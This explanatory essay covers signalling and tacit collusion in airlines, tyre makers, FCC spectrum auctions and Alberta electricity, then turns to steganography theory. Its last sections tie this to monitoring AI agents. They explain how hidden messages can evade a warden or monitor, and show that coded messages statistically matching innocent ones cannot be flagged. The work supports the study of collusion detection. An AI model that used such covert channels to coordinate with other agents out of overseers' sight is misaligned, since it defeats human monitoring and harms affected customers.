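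Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested whether such statements helped airlines coordinate. They collected transcripts of the airlines' earnings calls and recorded whether executives discussed the concept in each one. A promise to keep growth in line with demand or the economy could count without the exact phrase, which made the data more complete but required some judgement.

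They then matched the calls with data on the seats each airline offered on each route. They focused on routes where at least two "legacy" airlines competed, meaning airlines that existed before the US deregulated the industry in 1978. They compared times when every legacy airline on a route had discussed capacity discipline with times when at least one had not.

Suppose Delta competes with United on one route and with American on another. In one quarter, Delta and United talk about capacity discipline and American doesn't. If the talk helps airlines coordinate, Delta should offer fewer seats than usual on the route it shares with United, compared with the route it shares with American. Expensive fuel or general caution at Delta can't easily explain the difference, because either would affect both routes.

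Aryal and colleagues found that airlines offered about 2 percent fewer seats when every legacy airline on the route had discussed the concept. On a route with 10,000 seats a month, that is 200 seats, or slightly more than one full flight on a medium-sized jet. The estimate was between 1.13 and 1.45 percent in the 2018 draft, *Public Communication and Collusion in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden), 1.79 percent in a later draft, and 2.02 percent in the 2021 version. The exact size is therefore uncertain, but all three versions found a reduction.

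Aryal and colleagues found that seats fell only when the legacy airlines on a route had all discussed the concept. This is awkward for the innocent explanation, which is that each airline decided on its own to offer fewer seats, told its investors, and then did so. If that were true, seats should fall after an airline's own statement whatever its competitors say. An airline that hears a competitor promise to cut seats also usually has a reason to add some and pick up the passengers.

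A hidden cause could still affect particular routes. If demand is weakening in a region where United and Delta are both strong, both may talk about discipline and both may cut seats there. The 2018 draft therefore included further statistical tests of whether the airlines' talk was related to other influences on capacity after accounting for the controls. These tests can only detect influences that leave some trace in the data, so they can make a hidden cause less likely but can't rule it out.

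The result also depends on how a route is defined. Aryal and colleagues found the effect when they measured seats between pairs of airports, but could no longer detect it when they used pairs of cities, combining airports that serve the same city. This is a weakness, because many travellers to New York don't mind much which of its airports they use. If airlines were holding back seats to raise fares, the shortage should be visible across the city. The city-level test could also have lacked statistical power, because a larger market tends to include more airlines, which makes it less common for all of them to have used the same language.

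### The passengers' lawsuit

Passengers sued American, Delta, United and Southwest after reports in mid-2015 that the Justice Department was investigating the airlines. The passengers alleged that the airlines had conspired to limit capacity from January 2009 to mid-2015. The department later closed its investigation, reportedly because it had found no evidence that merited a case. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that American had settled with the passengers for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million. Delta and United asked the court to reject the claims without a trial.

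According to Delta, the passengers' lawyers had acknowledged that there was "no smoking gun". They had to build the case from circumstantial evidence, much of it statements by executives. The lawyers counted 230 references to "capacity discipline" during the six and a half years of the alleged conspiracy. A report by the airlines' expert contained only 39 from the twelve years before that period.

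That is roughly an elevenfold rise in the yearly rate, but the timing makes it less incriminating. Only 21 of the 39 earlier references came between 1997 and 2007, and the other 18 came in 2008 alone. The phrase was already spreading before the alleged conspiracy began, in a year when jet fuel reached $4.81 a gallon and the economy was in a deep recession. Those conditions gave each airline good reason to cut flights on its own. The passengers answered that jet fuel had fallen to $1.11 by March 2009 and that airlines kept limiting flights even after demand recovered.

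The airlines could also argue that they discussed capacity because investors wanted to hear about it. Analysts asked about capacity on every one of the defendants' earnings calls from early 2007 to the third quarter of 2019. Several airlines had been through bankruptcy, and investors worried that they would expand too fast again. An executive who refused to discuss capacity would have alarmed shareholders.

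Some statements set a standard that competitors could check. In October 2010 Delta's chief executive, Richard Anderson, defined discipline as keeping growth below that of GDP. Like U-Haul's 3 to 5 percent, this was a figure a rival could use, in this case to judge how much growth to tolerate. Unlike U-Haul's figure, it was also useful to investors, who wanted to know whether Delta was about to buy too many planes.

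Even with a number to check against, Delta and the passengers disagreed about whether Delta had kept to it. By Delta's figures, its capacity grew faster than GDP by 0.1 percentage points in 2013, 0.4 in 2014 and 0.8 in 2015. The passengers measured growth differently and found that Delta's capacity growth had matched GDP growth in 2014 and stayed below it in the first half of 2015.

Delta argued that nobody had punished it for growing, and that a conspiracy without punishment makes little sense. The passengers pointed to the summer of 2010, when Delta was bringing stored planes back into service. Doug Parker, who ran US Airways, was asked on an earnings call whether an airline might go on a "growth binge". He replied that "it won't be us" and that extra planes make all the airlines lose money. Delta's general counsel later said that employees had received messages they saw as attempts by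 other airlines to influence Delta's prices and capacity.

The general counsel's statement is some of the best evidence in the case because it shows how the recipient understood the messages. A Delta employee's note about "obvious retaliation" had provided the same kind of evidence in the fare database case. But Delta also said that it had rejected the attempts, so the statement is stronger evidence that someone was signalling than that Delta agreed.

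Investors could also punish an airline for growing. When one airline announced more capacity, every airline's share price could fall. Analysts called Delta's later expansion "totally unacceptable" and "bordering on out of control". The passengers saw investors and analysts as go-betweens who helped the airlines enforce a deal. But investors could have had their own reasons to press every airline to hold back, in which case airlines would have faced a penalty for growing even without an agreement.

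For the defence, United's economist, Mark Israel, found that capacity had not grown more slowly on routes served only by the alleged conspirators, where they would have had the most control. This seems to conflict with Aryal and colleagues' result, although he compared growth between types of route and they examined changes that followed particular statements. The passengers replied that they were alleging restraint across whole networks, which didn't require the airlines to limit capacity together on each route. They quoted Israel's own view that an airline can't cut capacity on a few chosen routes without affecting many others. That reply helps their case, but it fits poorly with the effect Aryal and colleagues found on specific routes.

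After the investigation began, the airlines stopped talking publicly about capacity discipline. The passengers treated this as a sign of guilt, while the airlines attributed it to caution. The passengers' economist found that fares and operating profits fell afterwards, which the airlines disputed. Fuel prices had already dropped in 2014, and the passengers accepted that cheaper fuel made an airline more likely to expand.

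In September 2023 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to end the case. The passengers needed evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the airlines had acted independently, and she concluded that they had enough. She noted that the record contained private communications about the need to hold together, as well as the public statements. She ruled only that a jury could reasonably infer a conspiracy. She then denied Delta and United permission to appeal immediately, according to MLex's *United, Delta denied quick appeal in US price-fixing case over domestic airfare* (2025).

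### Tyre makers and the screening of earnings calls

The airline lawsuits began with news of a government investigation, but the European Commission has used software to look for suspicious statements itself. On January 30, 2024, its officials made unannounced inspections of tyre manufacturers, including Michelin. They suspected the companies of coordinating the prices of new replacement tyres for cars and trucks, partly by signalling planned increases in public. According to *General Court*, a note on the case by the law firm Ashurst, the decision to inspect relied largely on what senior managers had said on earnings calls.

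Michelin challenged the inspection before the EU's General Court, which ruled on July 9, 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance* says the Commission screened "hundreds of thousands" of calls. Mondaq links the Commission's detection efforts with a large fall in leniency applications, in which a cartel member confesses in return for immunity or a smaller fine. Screening may be especially useful for detecting public signalling, because companies that have never met in secret have less to confess.

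A search on that scale will produce many false alarms. Suppose investigators screen 200,000 calls, 200 of which contain an unlawful signal. A very good screen might catch 180 of the 200 and wrongly flag only 1 percent of the innocent calls. That 1 percent is 1,998 calls, so only about one flagged call in twelve would contain a real signal. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever signals are rare. Investigators need other evidence before they can accuse anyone, and an inspection is one way to get it.

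The European Commission doesn't have to prove a cartel before it searches a company's offices, but it must have "sufficiently serious indicia", meaning solid enough grounds for suspicion. The General Court held that statements on earnings calls can meet this test. Luther's *No 'Carte blanche' for dawn raids under EU Antitrust Law* (2025) reports Michelin's objection that companies are required to communicate with investors. The court still did not annul the whole inspection decision, so a statement can be investigated even if it has a legitimate audience.

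The court did annul the decision for the period before January 16, 2019. Goodwin (2025) explains that the Commission's reasons for suspecting coordination in part of the period lacked clarity, detail and factual support. The Commission can't use evidence it seized about those earlier years, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025). Suspicious statements from one period therefore don't justify a search covering an earlier period for which investigators have no comparable evidence.

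This limit seems sensible, because without it investigators could use one ambiguous sentence to justify searching a company's whole history. But if companies agreed on a plan in private and only later began to mention it to investors, the best documents might date from before the first suspicious call, and the limit would exclude them.

Michelin said on July 17, 2025, that it did not intend to appeal, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025). Rubber Journal Asia's *Michelin wins partial win against EU over raids* reported that the Commission said it would study the ruling and consider possible next steps. The court had decided only whether the Commission could search Michelin's offices. The investigation still had to determine whether the tyre makers were speaking to one another or to their investors.

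## What happened after the channels were closed

Regulators closed the channels in the airline, spectrum and Alberta cases, though they can hardly stop companies from talking to investors. Each closure is a rough test of how much the signals mattered. If airlines needed ticket dates and footnote designators to keep fares high, fares should have fallen and stayed down after regulators closed that channel.

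### Airline fares after the settlements

Miller applied this test to the airline case. Fares change for many reasons, including fuel prices and recessions, so she compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement.

In Miller's data, the importance of multimarket contact, where the same airlines compete on many routes, similarly declined and then recovered. Two airlines that compete on fifty routes can hurt each other on all fifty, so each has more reason to leave the other's best routes alone. Ciliberto and Williams, in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, found that US airlines whose routes overlapped more kept their fares closer together and changed them less. Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

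Fares fell during the three-year investigation, while airlines still had their ticket dates and designators, and rose after they lost them in 1993 and 1994. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the codes were essential to keeping fares high. A simpler explanation is that airlines priced cautiously while the government was examining their fares and became less cautious once it had settled.

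Other changes in the industry could also have raised fares. A recovery in demand should have raised ticket sales too, but Miller found that sales in the affected markets declined. Higher costs would fit that decline better, if costs rose more in the affected markets than in the others. Neither explanation easily accounts for the change in multimarket contact. The comparison still depends on how similar the two groups of markets were. If the largest airlines competed with each other in most of the affected markets, for example, financial trouble at one of those airlines could have changed fares there and not elsewhere.

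The result suggests that airlines could coordinate without the banned fields, though the decree may still have kept fares from rising further.

Airlines could still coordinate by testing increases over a weekend and by avoiding provoking one another. In 2013 the Department of Justice alleged in *Justice Department Files Antitrust Lawsuit Challenging Proposed Merger* that when American, Delta or United flew a route nonstop, the others routinely matched its fare even if they offered only connecting flights. A connecting flight is less convenient, so an airline would normally sell it for less, as US Airways did at discounts of up to 40 percent. The department said the other three wanted to avoid a costly fare war, and an airline can follow that policy without sending anyone a message.

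### American's travel dates

In March 2002 American tried to raise fares for business travellers by requiring them to buy certain discounted tickets at least seven days before a flight, instead of three. McCartney (2002), in *Airfare Wars Show Why Deals Arrive and Depart*, reported one airline's estimate that about half of its business travellers bought the three-day fares and would have to pay about 10 percent more under the new rule.

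Only Continental matched the change everywhere. American withdrew it in its other competitors' hub markets, then offered $99 one-way fares in ten of the nonstop markets of each of Northwest, United, Delta and US Airways. It left Continental's markets alone. Northwest responded with similar fares in 20 of American's markets. American extended its cheap fares to 20 Northwest markets, and Northwest extended its own to 160 of American's, including Dallas–Miami, where Northwest charged $198 for a round trip with a connection and American's unrestricted nonstop fare was $1,684.

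American's spokesman declined to discuss its pricing decisions, but the reason for its choice of markets was fairly clear, since American had spared the one airline that went along with it. Customers could actually buy these fares, and the 1994 decree stated that offering a fare in any market was not by itself a violation.

According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), the department asked the court to find American in contempt of the decree for publishing a fare with a longer advance-purchase requirement that applied only to travel after a future date. American agreed to pay $3 million.

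The decree had banned first ticket dates but allowed travel dates, which could serve almost the same purpose here. Suppose that on March 10 an airline raises its advance-purchase requirement from three days to seven, but only for travel from May 1. The new rule affects only people who book less than a week before they fly, and nobody can do that for a May flight until late April. The airline therefore has about six weeks to see whether its rivals will copy the rule. If they don't, it can drop the rule before losing any passengers.

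The Department of Justice had foreseen this in 1994 and read the ban on revealing planned fares as covering travel dates used this way. But airlines could still publish travel dates, so the department had to argue that this particular date had little or no meaning for customers.

American rejected the government's account of both the decree and the facts. In a statement that Breaking Travel News published as *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*, it called the matter a "technical dispute" about a change it had made in 2002 to purchase requirements on some fares, and said it had settled to avoid costly litigation. The change was probably the one McCartney described, although neither American nor the department identified it precisely.

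The department announced the settlement on August 6, 2004, four days before the ten-year decree was due to expire. *Settlement Agreement and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2004) barred American for seven years from using travel dates to start or match a fare increase. It also barred American from using them when it started or extended a "cross market initiative", which meant offering cheap fares in a competitor's important markets because the competitor had offered a discount or refused to match an increase. American could still use travel dates for seasons, holidays and special events, but had to record each one.

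The order counted a change as a fare increase only if American should reasonably have known that it would lose sales unless other airlines matched it. An investigator can check that from fares and bookings without deciding what message, if any, American meant to send. But the order applied only to American and restricted only the dates, so American could still have repeated the $99 fares without the dates.

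Airline pricing staff were still treating fares as messages long after the decree expired. View from the Wing's *How Airlines Collude To Raise Prices, Right In Front Of Regulators* quotes a court ruling about an alliance between American and JetBlue. In February 2019, before the two airlines had discussed the alliance, American kept its last-minute Boston–Los Angeles fare at $139 while its rivals tried to raise theirs. JetBlue responded by filing fares of exactly $139 on five routes to and from American's hubs. A year later, a JetBlue analyst wrote that she would "try to flash American" through the shared fare database over a $44 fare between Boston and Philadelphia. The matching amounts closely resemble American's Dallas–Atlanta fares thirty years earlier. The documents show what JetBlue was trying to do, but not whether American understood or changed its fares in response.

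### Fixed bids and hidden names

The FCC could be stricter than the Department of Justice because it wrote the rules of its own auctions. Starting with its sixteenth auction, it stopped bidders from typing in their own amounts and made them choose from a menu, a system called click-box bidding (Bajari and Yeo, 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*). The menu typically had nine amounts. The lowest was the minimum acceptable bid, and the others were that bid multiplied by 1.1, 1.2 and so on, then rounded.

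Bidders now had to choose from nine amounts. If the minimum bid for a licence was $300,000, the next choices were $330,000 and $360,000, so US West could not have bid $313,378. The choice of amount could still convey a little information, but in this example any amount above the minimum raised the bid by at least $30,000, whereas signalling with the last three digits had cost less than $1,000. The FCC also limited how often bidders could withdraw bids, since Omnipoint had used withdrawals to get NextWave's attention at no cost.

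The menu did not stop bidders from punishing one another. In a 2006 auction, T-Mobile had held the high bid for Hawaii since round 55, and Cavalier Wireless had held the high bid for Columbia, Missouri, since round 62. Cavalier then bid on Hawaii. In round 117 T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Columbia, the only time it did so in the auction. Cavalier recovered Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again. To retaliate, T-Mobile needed to know only who had outbid it and what else that company wanted.

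The FCC had considered hiding bidders' names in the 2006 auction. It decided to publish them if the bidders were together eligible to buy at least three times as much spectrum as was for sale, because it thought strong competition made collusion less of a worry. The ratio was 3.04, so it published the names. In its 2008 auction of the 700 MHz band, it showed only the highest bid on each licence after each round and kept the bidders' names secret until the auction ended.

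Bajari and Yeo compared bidding in these two auctions and two earlier ones.

| Auction | Amounts a bidder could choose | Names shown | Bids at the minimum | Bids over 5% above it | High bidders raising their own bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Any above the minimum | Yes | 51.3% | 4.3% | 2.04% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | 9 | Yes | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.23% |
| AWS-1, 2006 | 9 | Yes | 98.5% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
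| 700 MHz, 2008 | 1, or 3 for some licences | No | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.77% |

The menu produced much of the rise from 51 to 99 percent. Most of the C-block bids above the minimum were only slightly above it, which was no longer possible when the next box was 10 percent higher. The fall in large jumps, from 4.3 to about 1 percent, is a better measure of changed behaviour, but it doesn't work for 2008, when bidders on most licences had only one amount to choose. High bidders also raised their own bids about ten times as often in 2008 as in 2006, which doesn't fit a steady move towards simpler bidding.

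Another of Bajari and Yeo's tests checks whether a company's bids are consistent with buying whatever offers it the best value at current prices. Suppose it bids on licence A in one round and switches to licence B in a later one. Let *v* be the value it puts on a licence, *p* the price in the earlier round and *q* the price in the later one. Choosing A first implies that *v*(A) − *p*(A) ≥ *v*(B) − *p*(B), and choosing B later implies that *v*(B) − *q*(B) ≥ *v*(A) − *q*(A). Adding the two cancels the values and leaves *q*(B) − *q*(A) ≤ *p*(B) − *p*(A), so B's price must not have risen by more than A's. An investigator can check this without knowing what either licence is worth to the company. A punishing bid will often fail the test, because the company makes it for a reason unrelated to the licence's price.

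In the C-block auction, a significant share of switches failed this test in almost every round before round 93 of roughly 180. In most rounds after round 33 of the 2008 auction, every switch passed. The other two auctions fell in between. But a company may also fail the test because it has a limited budget or because one licence is worth more to it when it also has another. The C block was reserved for smaller companies, which may well have had tighter budgets than the large companies that dominated the 2008 auction.

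Bajari and Yeo also searched the last two auctions for retaliation, using rules much like those of Cramton and Schwartz. They found 38 bouts in 2006 and 17 in 2008 under their strictest rules, and 317 and 275 under their loosest. The 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, so retaliation per bid fell by more than these counts did.

Bidders in 2008 couldn't see whom they were bidding against, so most of that year's 17 bouts were probably coincidences, unless bidders guessed their rivals' identities well. If coincidences rise in proportion to the number of bids, about eight of the bouts identified by the same rules in 2006 would have been coincidences too. That would leave about 30 that chance doesn't explain, which is reasonable evidence that hiding the names made a difference.

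The evidence about the digits is weaker. Bajari and Yeo did not study the auction in which Mercury and US West used market numbers, so their figures don't show how bidding changed after those codes became impossible. The C-block auction also had no minimum opening bids, and its licences and bidders differed from those in the later auctions. Bajari and Yeo think the new rules made collusion harder, but they say that bidders may have found less obvious methods, or that there may have been no collusion and their tests are inadequate.

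### Alberta's prices without the late changes

In Alberta, Olmstead and colleagues tried to measure how the hourly report had affected prices while the operator still published it. The last report a company could use for any given hour came out about 50 minutes before the deadline for changing its offers. The researchers had confidential records of when each change was made. For each of the 52,584 hours from 2010 to 2015, they undid the price changes companies had made in the final hour before the deadline, then recalculated the market price. They also accounted for how large industrial customers and importers would have reacted to the different price.

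The actual price averaged $59.06 per MWh, and the recalculated one averaged $56.58. The late changes therefore added $2.48 per MWh, or 4.2 percent of the actual price, for a total of about $1.14 billion over the six years. They had the most effect when spare capacity was fairly low and almost none at night, when companies had little power over prices.

On September 6, 2011, for example, the report published shortly after 6 a.m. showed no offers between $620 and $955.65. Before the 7 a.m. deadline, companies repriced 542 MW of power for the hour starting at 9 a.m. to between $920.56 and $955.01, just under the top of the gap. The market price for that hour was $848.80, but it would have been $295.43 without the late changes.

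Olmstead and colleagues use this hour to show how companies could learn from the report and raise prices independently. But their list of changes also includes eleven new prices, including $924.38 and $939.47, whose cents match TransCanada's endings for the sixth of the month. Together these account for 332 of the 542 MW. TransCanada used its endings in nearly every hour, so finding them here doesn't prove that it was signalling. The price changes fit an account in which each company filled the gap for its own benefit, but they also fit one in which rivals could see who was filling it. The study did not try to separate the two.

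TransCanada dropped its endings in August 2013, and Capital Power's one-dollar steps were fairly common only until July 2014. If the report had raised prices mainly because those patterns identified the companies, its effect should have shrunk by 2015. Instead, late changes added 8.4 percent to the price that year, compared with 3.1 percent in 2011 and 2.8 percent in 2012. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the effect grew, but it clearly outlasted both patterns. Companies may still have recognised one another by their block sizes, or may not have needed to know whose offers they were reading.

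The estimate assumes that the report caused the late changes. Companies also learned other things in that last hour, and some would have changed their offers anyway, which would make the estimate too high. It could be too low, because earlier reports may have influenced earlier changes that the study left in place.

Olmstead and colleagues also had a stake in the answer. Olmstead headed the Market Surveillance Administrator, the regulator that had asked for the report to end, and Ayres was its chief economist. Lomas worked for Ofgem, the British energy regulator. They acknowledge that the Administrator based its 2015 request on an earlier version of these results. Their stake doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them because the calculation depends on confidential records.

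The study also has no data from after May 2017, when publication ended, so it estimates the effect that closing the channel should have had rather than measuring the actual effect. Market prices alone can't show that effect either. TransCanada's *Power Market Update March 2017* (2017) put the average price for 2016 at $18.28, down 45 percent from the year before, while the operator was still publishing the report. TransCanada's *Alberta Power Marketing Update January 2018* (2018) put the 2017 average at about $22, so prices rose in the year the report ended. Neither change is strong evidence of the report's effect, because a government body had meanwhile taken control of almost 30 percent of the province's generating capacity.

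### Where the coordination went

American's travel date is the best evidence that a signal moved from a closed field to an open one. Investigators could recognise the signal because the date was of little use to customers but very useful to American. The department also knew what to look for because it had described the same trick ten years earlier. Anyone who removes a field from AI agents' messages could likewise list the remaining fields and what each might replace.

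The $99 fares and T-Mobile's bid on Columbia needed no substitute field because they were ordinary offers whose meaning came from who made them, where and when. The FCC could weaken this kind of retaliation by hiding bidders' names, but the Department of Justice could not do the same for fares, because an airline has to tell customers whose flight they are buying.

Overall price data can't show whether airlines had invented a new code, relied on weekend increases, or simply understood that a fare war would hurt them all, because the rise in fares that Miller found would look the same in each case. Alberta's prices have the same problem, and several companies there could also have raised prices separately.

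### What honest users lost

Honest bidders lost very little when they could no longer choose the last digits of their bids. They couldn't add a dollar to break a tie, but the menu also prevented typing errors. Several bidders had accidentally added a zero, making their bids ten times too large.

Hiding names was more controversial. MetroPCS, a mobile phone company, argued that it would hurt small bidders, whose lenders were reassured when established companies bid for similar licences. Peter Cramton, who had helped expose the code bids, argued on behalf of AT&T that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. The phone company Alltel proposed a compromise in which the FCC would publish how much each bidder was still eligible to buy. Verizon and Google supported the FCC's plan.

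In Alberta, the late changes lowered the market price in 23 percent of hours and raised it in 14 percent, but the increases were larger, so the average price rose. Some companies apparently saw from the report that their offers were too high to be accepted and cut them. Customers lost the benefit of those cuts when publication ended.

The FCC and the Alberta operator limited the damage by delaying the release of information. The FCC released the bidders' names after the auction, and the Alberta operator still had to publish the named offers after sixty days. By then it was too late for rivals to use the information to respond, but researchers and investigators could still study it. Delay could not help air travellers in the same way, because notice of a fare increase is useful only before the increase takes effect.

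## What reading messages can and cannot establish

### Why an unverified report can support high prices

Hiding bidders' names until the auction ends works because companies need to know quickly what their rivals are doing. In many industries they can't find out at all. Suppose two cement producers keep their prices high but negotiate privately with their customers. If one's sales fall, it can't tell whether demand is weak or the other is secretly undercutting it, a problem the economist George Stigler analysed in 1964.

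*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) derives a condition for high prices to survive when sellers may miss a price cut. Let *C* be a seller's profit per period while both keep prices high, *U* its profit in a period when it undercuts the other, and *N* its profit under ordinary competition. The other seller notices an undercut with probability *q* and then competes forever. Finally, let *d* be what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to the seller today. Undercutting doesn't pay if

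*q* × (*C* − *N*) × *d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *U* − *C*.

The left side is the expected loss after undercutting, and the right side is the immediate gain from it. For example, suppose *C* is $10 million, *U* is $16 million and *N* is $4 million. If the rival always notices the undercutting, the seller holds its price as long as it values a dollar earned next period at 50 cents or more. If the rival notices only one time in ten, the seller has to value that dollar at 91 cents or more.

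Firms can therefore sustain high prices more easily if they get better at noticing cuts. *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) showed that cheap talk can help them do this. In its version of Stigler's model, firms can't see their rivals' prices or sales. For a given level of patience, and under certain conditions, firms that talk can get close to perfect collusion, while those that don't always fall short of it by some margin.

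The firms communicate by reporting their sales to each other. When both charge the same high price, their sales tend to rise and fall together. A firm that secretly cuts its price weakens this link, so it can no longer infer much about the other firm's sales from its own and doesn't know what to report.

Suppose that when the two firms charge equal prices, they both have a good month or both have a bad month 90 percent of the time. Honest reports then match 90 percent of the time. A firm that undercuts has a good month regardless, so whatever it reports will match only half the time. If a mismatch starts a price war, undercutting raises the chance of one from 10 to 50 percent. A firm that hasn't undercut has good reason to report honestly, because its own sales are its best predictor of what the other will report.

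These invented figures illustrate a problem with the arrangement, since honest firms sometimes end up in a price war by accident. Spector (2019), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, describes how sales reports can reduce this problem. After an unexpected swing in sales, firms can use the reports to shift market share between them instead of starting a price war. This can work even if nobody can verify the reports until the real figures come out later.

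A monitor who read these messages would find only sales figures, with no price, threat or proposal. In Awaya and Krishna's account, the figures are true when nobody has cheated. They support high prices because of how each firm will respond if the figures don't match, and no message contains that response.

The airlines had less use for such reports because they could see each other's fares. They needed labels instead, and a label works only if both sides understand it.

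### How a number gets its meaning

The philosopher David Lewis explained in 1969 how a signal can acquire a meaning without any prior language. Suppose a lookout can raise a red or a green flag, and a sailor has to choose between two harbours. Red can mean the north harbour and green the south, or the other way round. Either rule works if both people follow it, and neither gains by switching alone.

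This holds for any convention that sender and receiver both follow. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes this point in applying Lewis's idea to AI agents. Ten flags can be paired with ten harbours in 3,628,800 ways, all of which work equally well.

The digits 378 meant Rochester only because every bidder had the FCC's list of markets and could expect the others to think of it. Two bidders who had met beforehand could have used a private list instead, and a search for market numbers would not have found their signals.

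A listener can also understand a signal without going along with it. The lookout and the boat's crew share a goal, but US West and McLeod were competing for Rochester. Denamganaï points out that when interests conflict, a listener's response depends on whether it trusts the speaker as well as whether it understands. McLeod bid for Rochester again after the first coded bid, so an investigator who had decoded the coded message correctly would still not have found an agreement.

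### How much information fits in a bid

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits. The last three digits of a bid can take 1,000 values, so they can carry up to 9.97 bits. Naming one of 493 markets takes 8.95 bits, so the digits can encode any market number.

Naming one of the 1,479 licences would take 10.53 bits, slightly more than three digits can hold. Bidders only had to name the market, because a rival bidding for Rochester already knew which of the three licences there was contested. The digits contained no instruction, so McLeod had to infer from losing Waterloo that US West wanted it to stop bidding for Rochester.

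Each bid chosen from the FCC's later menu of nine amounts can carry 3.17 bits. A bidder would need three bids to name one of 493 markets, since two bids allow only 81 combinations and three allow 729. Signalling this way would also be expensive, since a bidder who used all nine amounts equally often would bid 40 percent above the minimum on average.

But it takes only one bit to accept or refuse an offer, or to tell a rival to keep or cut a price. Although the menu made it hard to name a market, bidders could still easily answer a question they both already had in mind.

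Bidders could also still signal through their choice of which licence to bid on. A choice among 1,479 licences can carry up to 10.53 bits, more than the digits ever did. T-Mobile used this channel in 2006 when it answered a bid on Hawaii with a bid on Columbia. An auction can't close the channel without preventing people from bidding for the licences they want.

### How often a match happens by chance

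A bid's last three digits can match a market's number by accident. If bidders chose those digits at random, with all 1,000 endings equally likely, 49 percent of bids would end in some market's number, or about 11,400 of the 23,157 bids in the 1996–97 auction.

The chance that a bid ends in one particular market's number by accident is one in a thousand. If each bidder was fighting over one market whenever it bid, about 23 of the 23,157 bids would name that market by accident. Cramton and Schwartz counted more than 90 bids ending in market numbers as part of coded exchanges. If 90 is the true number, about four in five bids that named the contested market would be real messages. If an investigator instead flagged every bid that ended in any market number, fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged bids would be real messages.

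Real bidders didn't choose digits at random. In the contest over Rochester, twelve of the fourteen bids in the three markets shown earlier ended in 000, which is not a market number. Such round bids make accidental matches with market numbers rarer.

Bidders' other habits make endings that match market numbers more common than chance would. Cramton and Schwartz set aside 1,551 bids ending in 1, the number for Aberdeen, South Dakota. If they mean the ending 001, random digits would have produced only about 23 such bids. NorthCoast's signature, 011, was also a market number, so a simple search would have flagged its ordinary bids. In earlier auctions, the phone company GTE had signed its bids with the digits that spell its name on a telephone keypad. Cramton and Schwartz give these digits as 378, the same as in US West's message, although a keypad gives 483. Both 378 and 483 are market numbers.

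The one-in-a-thousand figure also assumes that only one market would count as a match. A company fighting over ten markets has a one-in-a-hundred chance of naming one of them by accident with each bid. At that rate, there would be about 230 accidental matches over the whole auction.

Context helps by reducing the number of bids in which a coincidence could look like a message. Cramton and Schwartz's rules about timing and motive left 559 candidates after round 40, without using the bids' final digits. If those digits were random and there were one contested market per candidate, we would expect fewer than one of the 559 to name its market by chance.

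A repeated match is better evidence than a single one, but only if a habit can't explain it. If bid endings are random and independent, the chance that US West's bids on Waterloo and Marshalltown would both end in Rochester's number is one in a million. But a company with a lucky number would repeat it too. Mercury's digits in the fight over Lubbock are harder to explain by habit, because they changed with the market. The exchange over Indianapolis is stronger evidence still, since both companies used the same digits.

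The FCC had also published its market numbers before the auction, so investigators couldn't have invented the code to fit the bids. Someone searching AI agents' messages may have no such list and could try many rules based on wording, punctuation, length or timing. If 20 rules each produced an accidental match once in a thousand messages, a record as long as the auction's would contain about 460 accidental matches.

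### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described two accomplices locked in separate cells. The warden lets them exchange letters because he hopes to fool them with a forged one, but he insists on reading everything they write. The prisoners want to plan an escape in letters that look harmless to him.

The idea came from arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a system to let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos, without learning which silos held them. The messages would need digital signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans couldn't forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could also carry a hidden message. A message identifying one silo out of 1,000 needs about ten bits,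 the same amount of information that three digits of a bid can carry.

Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the sender hides a secret in some of the bits that prove a message is genuine, which makes the message easier to forge. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing correctly. If the sender uses ten of those bits for a secret, the forger's chance rises to about one in a thousand. The visible text doesn't change, and under fairly reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

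Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden has to decide whether a message came from an innocent source or one that hides secrets. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability that an innocent source produces message *m*, and *S*(*m*) the probability that the secretive one does. Cachin measures the difference by the relative entropy,

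*D* = Σ *P*(*m*) log₂ [*P*(*m*) / *S*(*m*)],

summed over all possible messages. *D* is zero if the two distributions are identical, and a larger *D* means that the warden can tell them apart from fewer messages.

Suppose honest bidders end 90 percent of their bids in 000 and a signalling bidder ends only 50 percent that way. If the warden looks only at whether a bid ends in 000, *D* is 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits per bid. One bid is weak evidence, but after ten bids the warden can flag anyone with at least four that don't end in 000. If the bids are independent, this rule catches 83 percent of signalling bidders and wrongly flags 1.3 percent of honest ones.

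### When coded and innocent messages look the same

If the signalling bidder also ended 90 percent of its bids in 000, *D* would be zero and the warden's rule would flag 1.3 percent of both groups. No other rule would do better on this evidence. Any rule for reading messages flags some set of messages, and if coded and innocent messages have the same distribution, the same share of each falls into that set. A monitor that flags 5 percent of innocent messages then catches 5 percent of coded ones, the same as if it flagged 5 percent of all messages at random.

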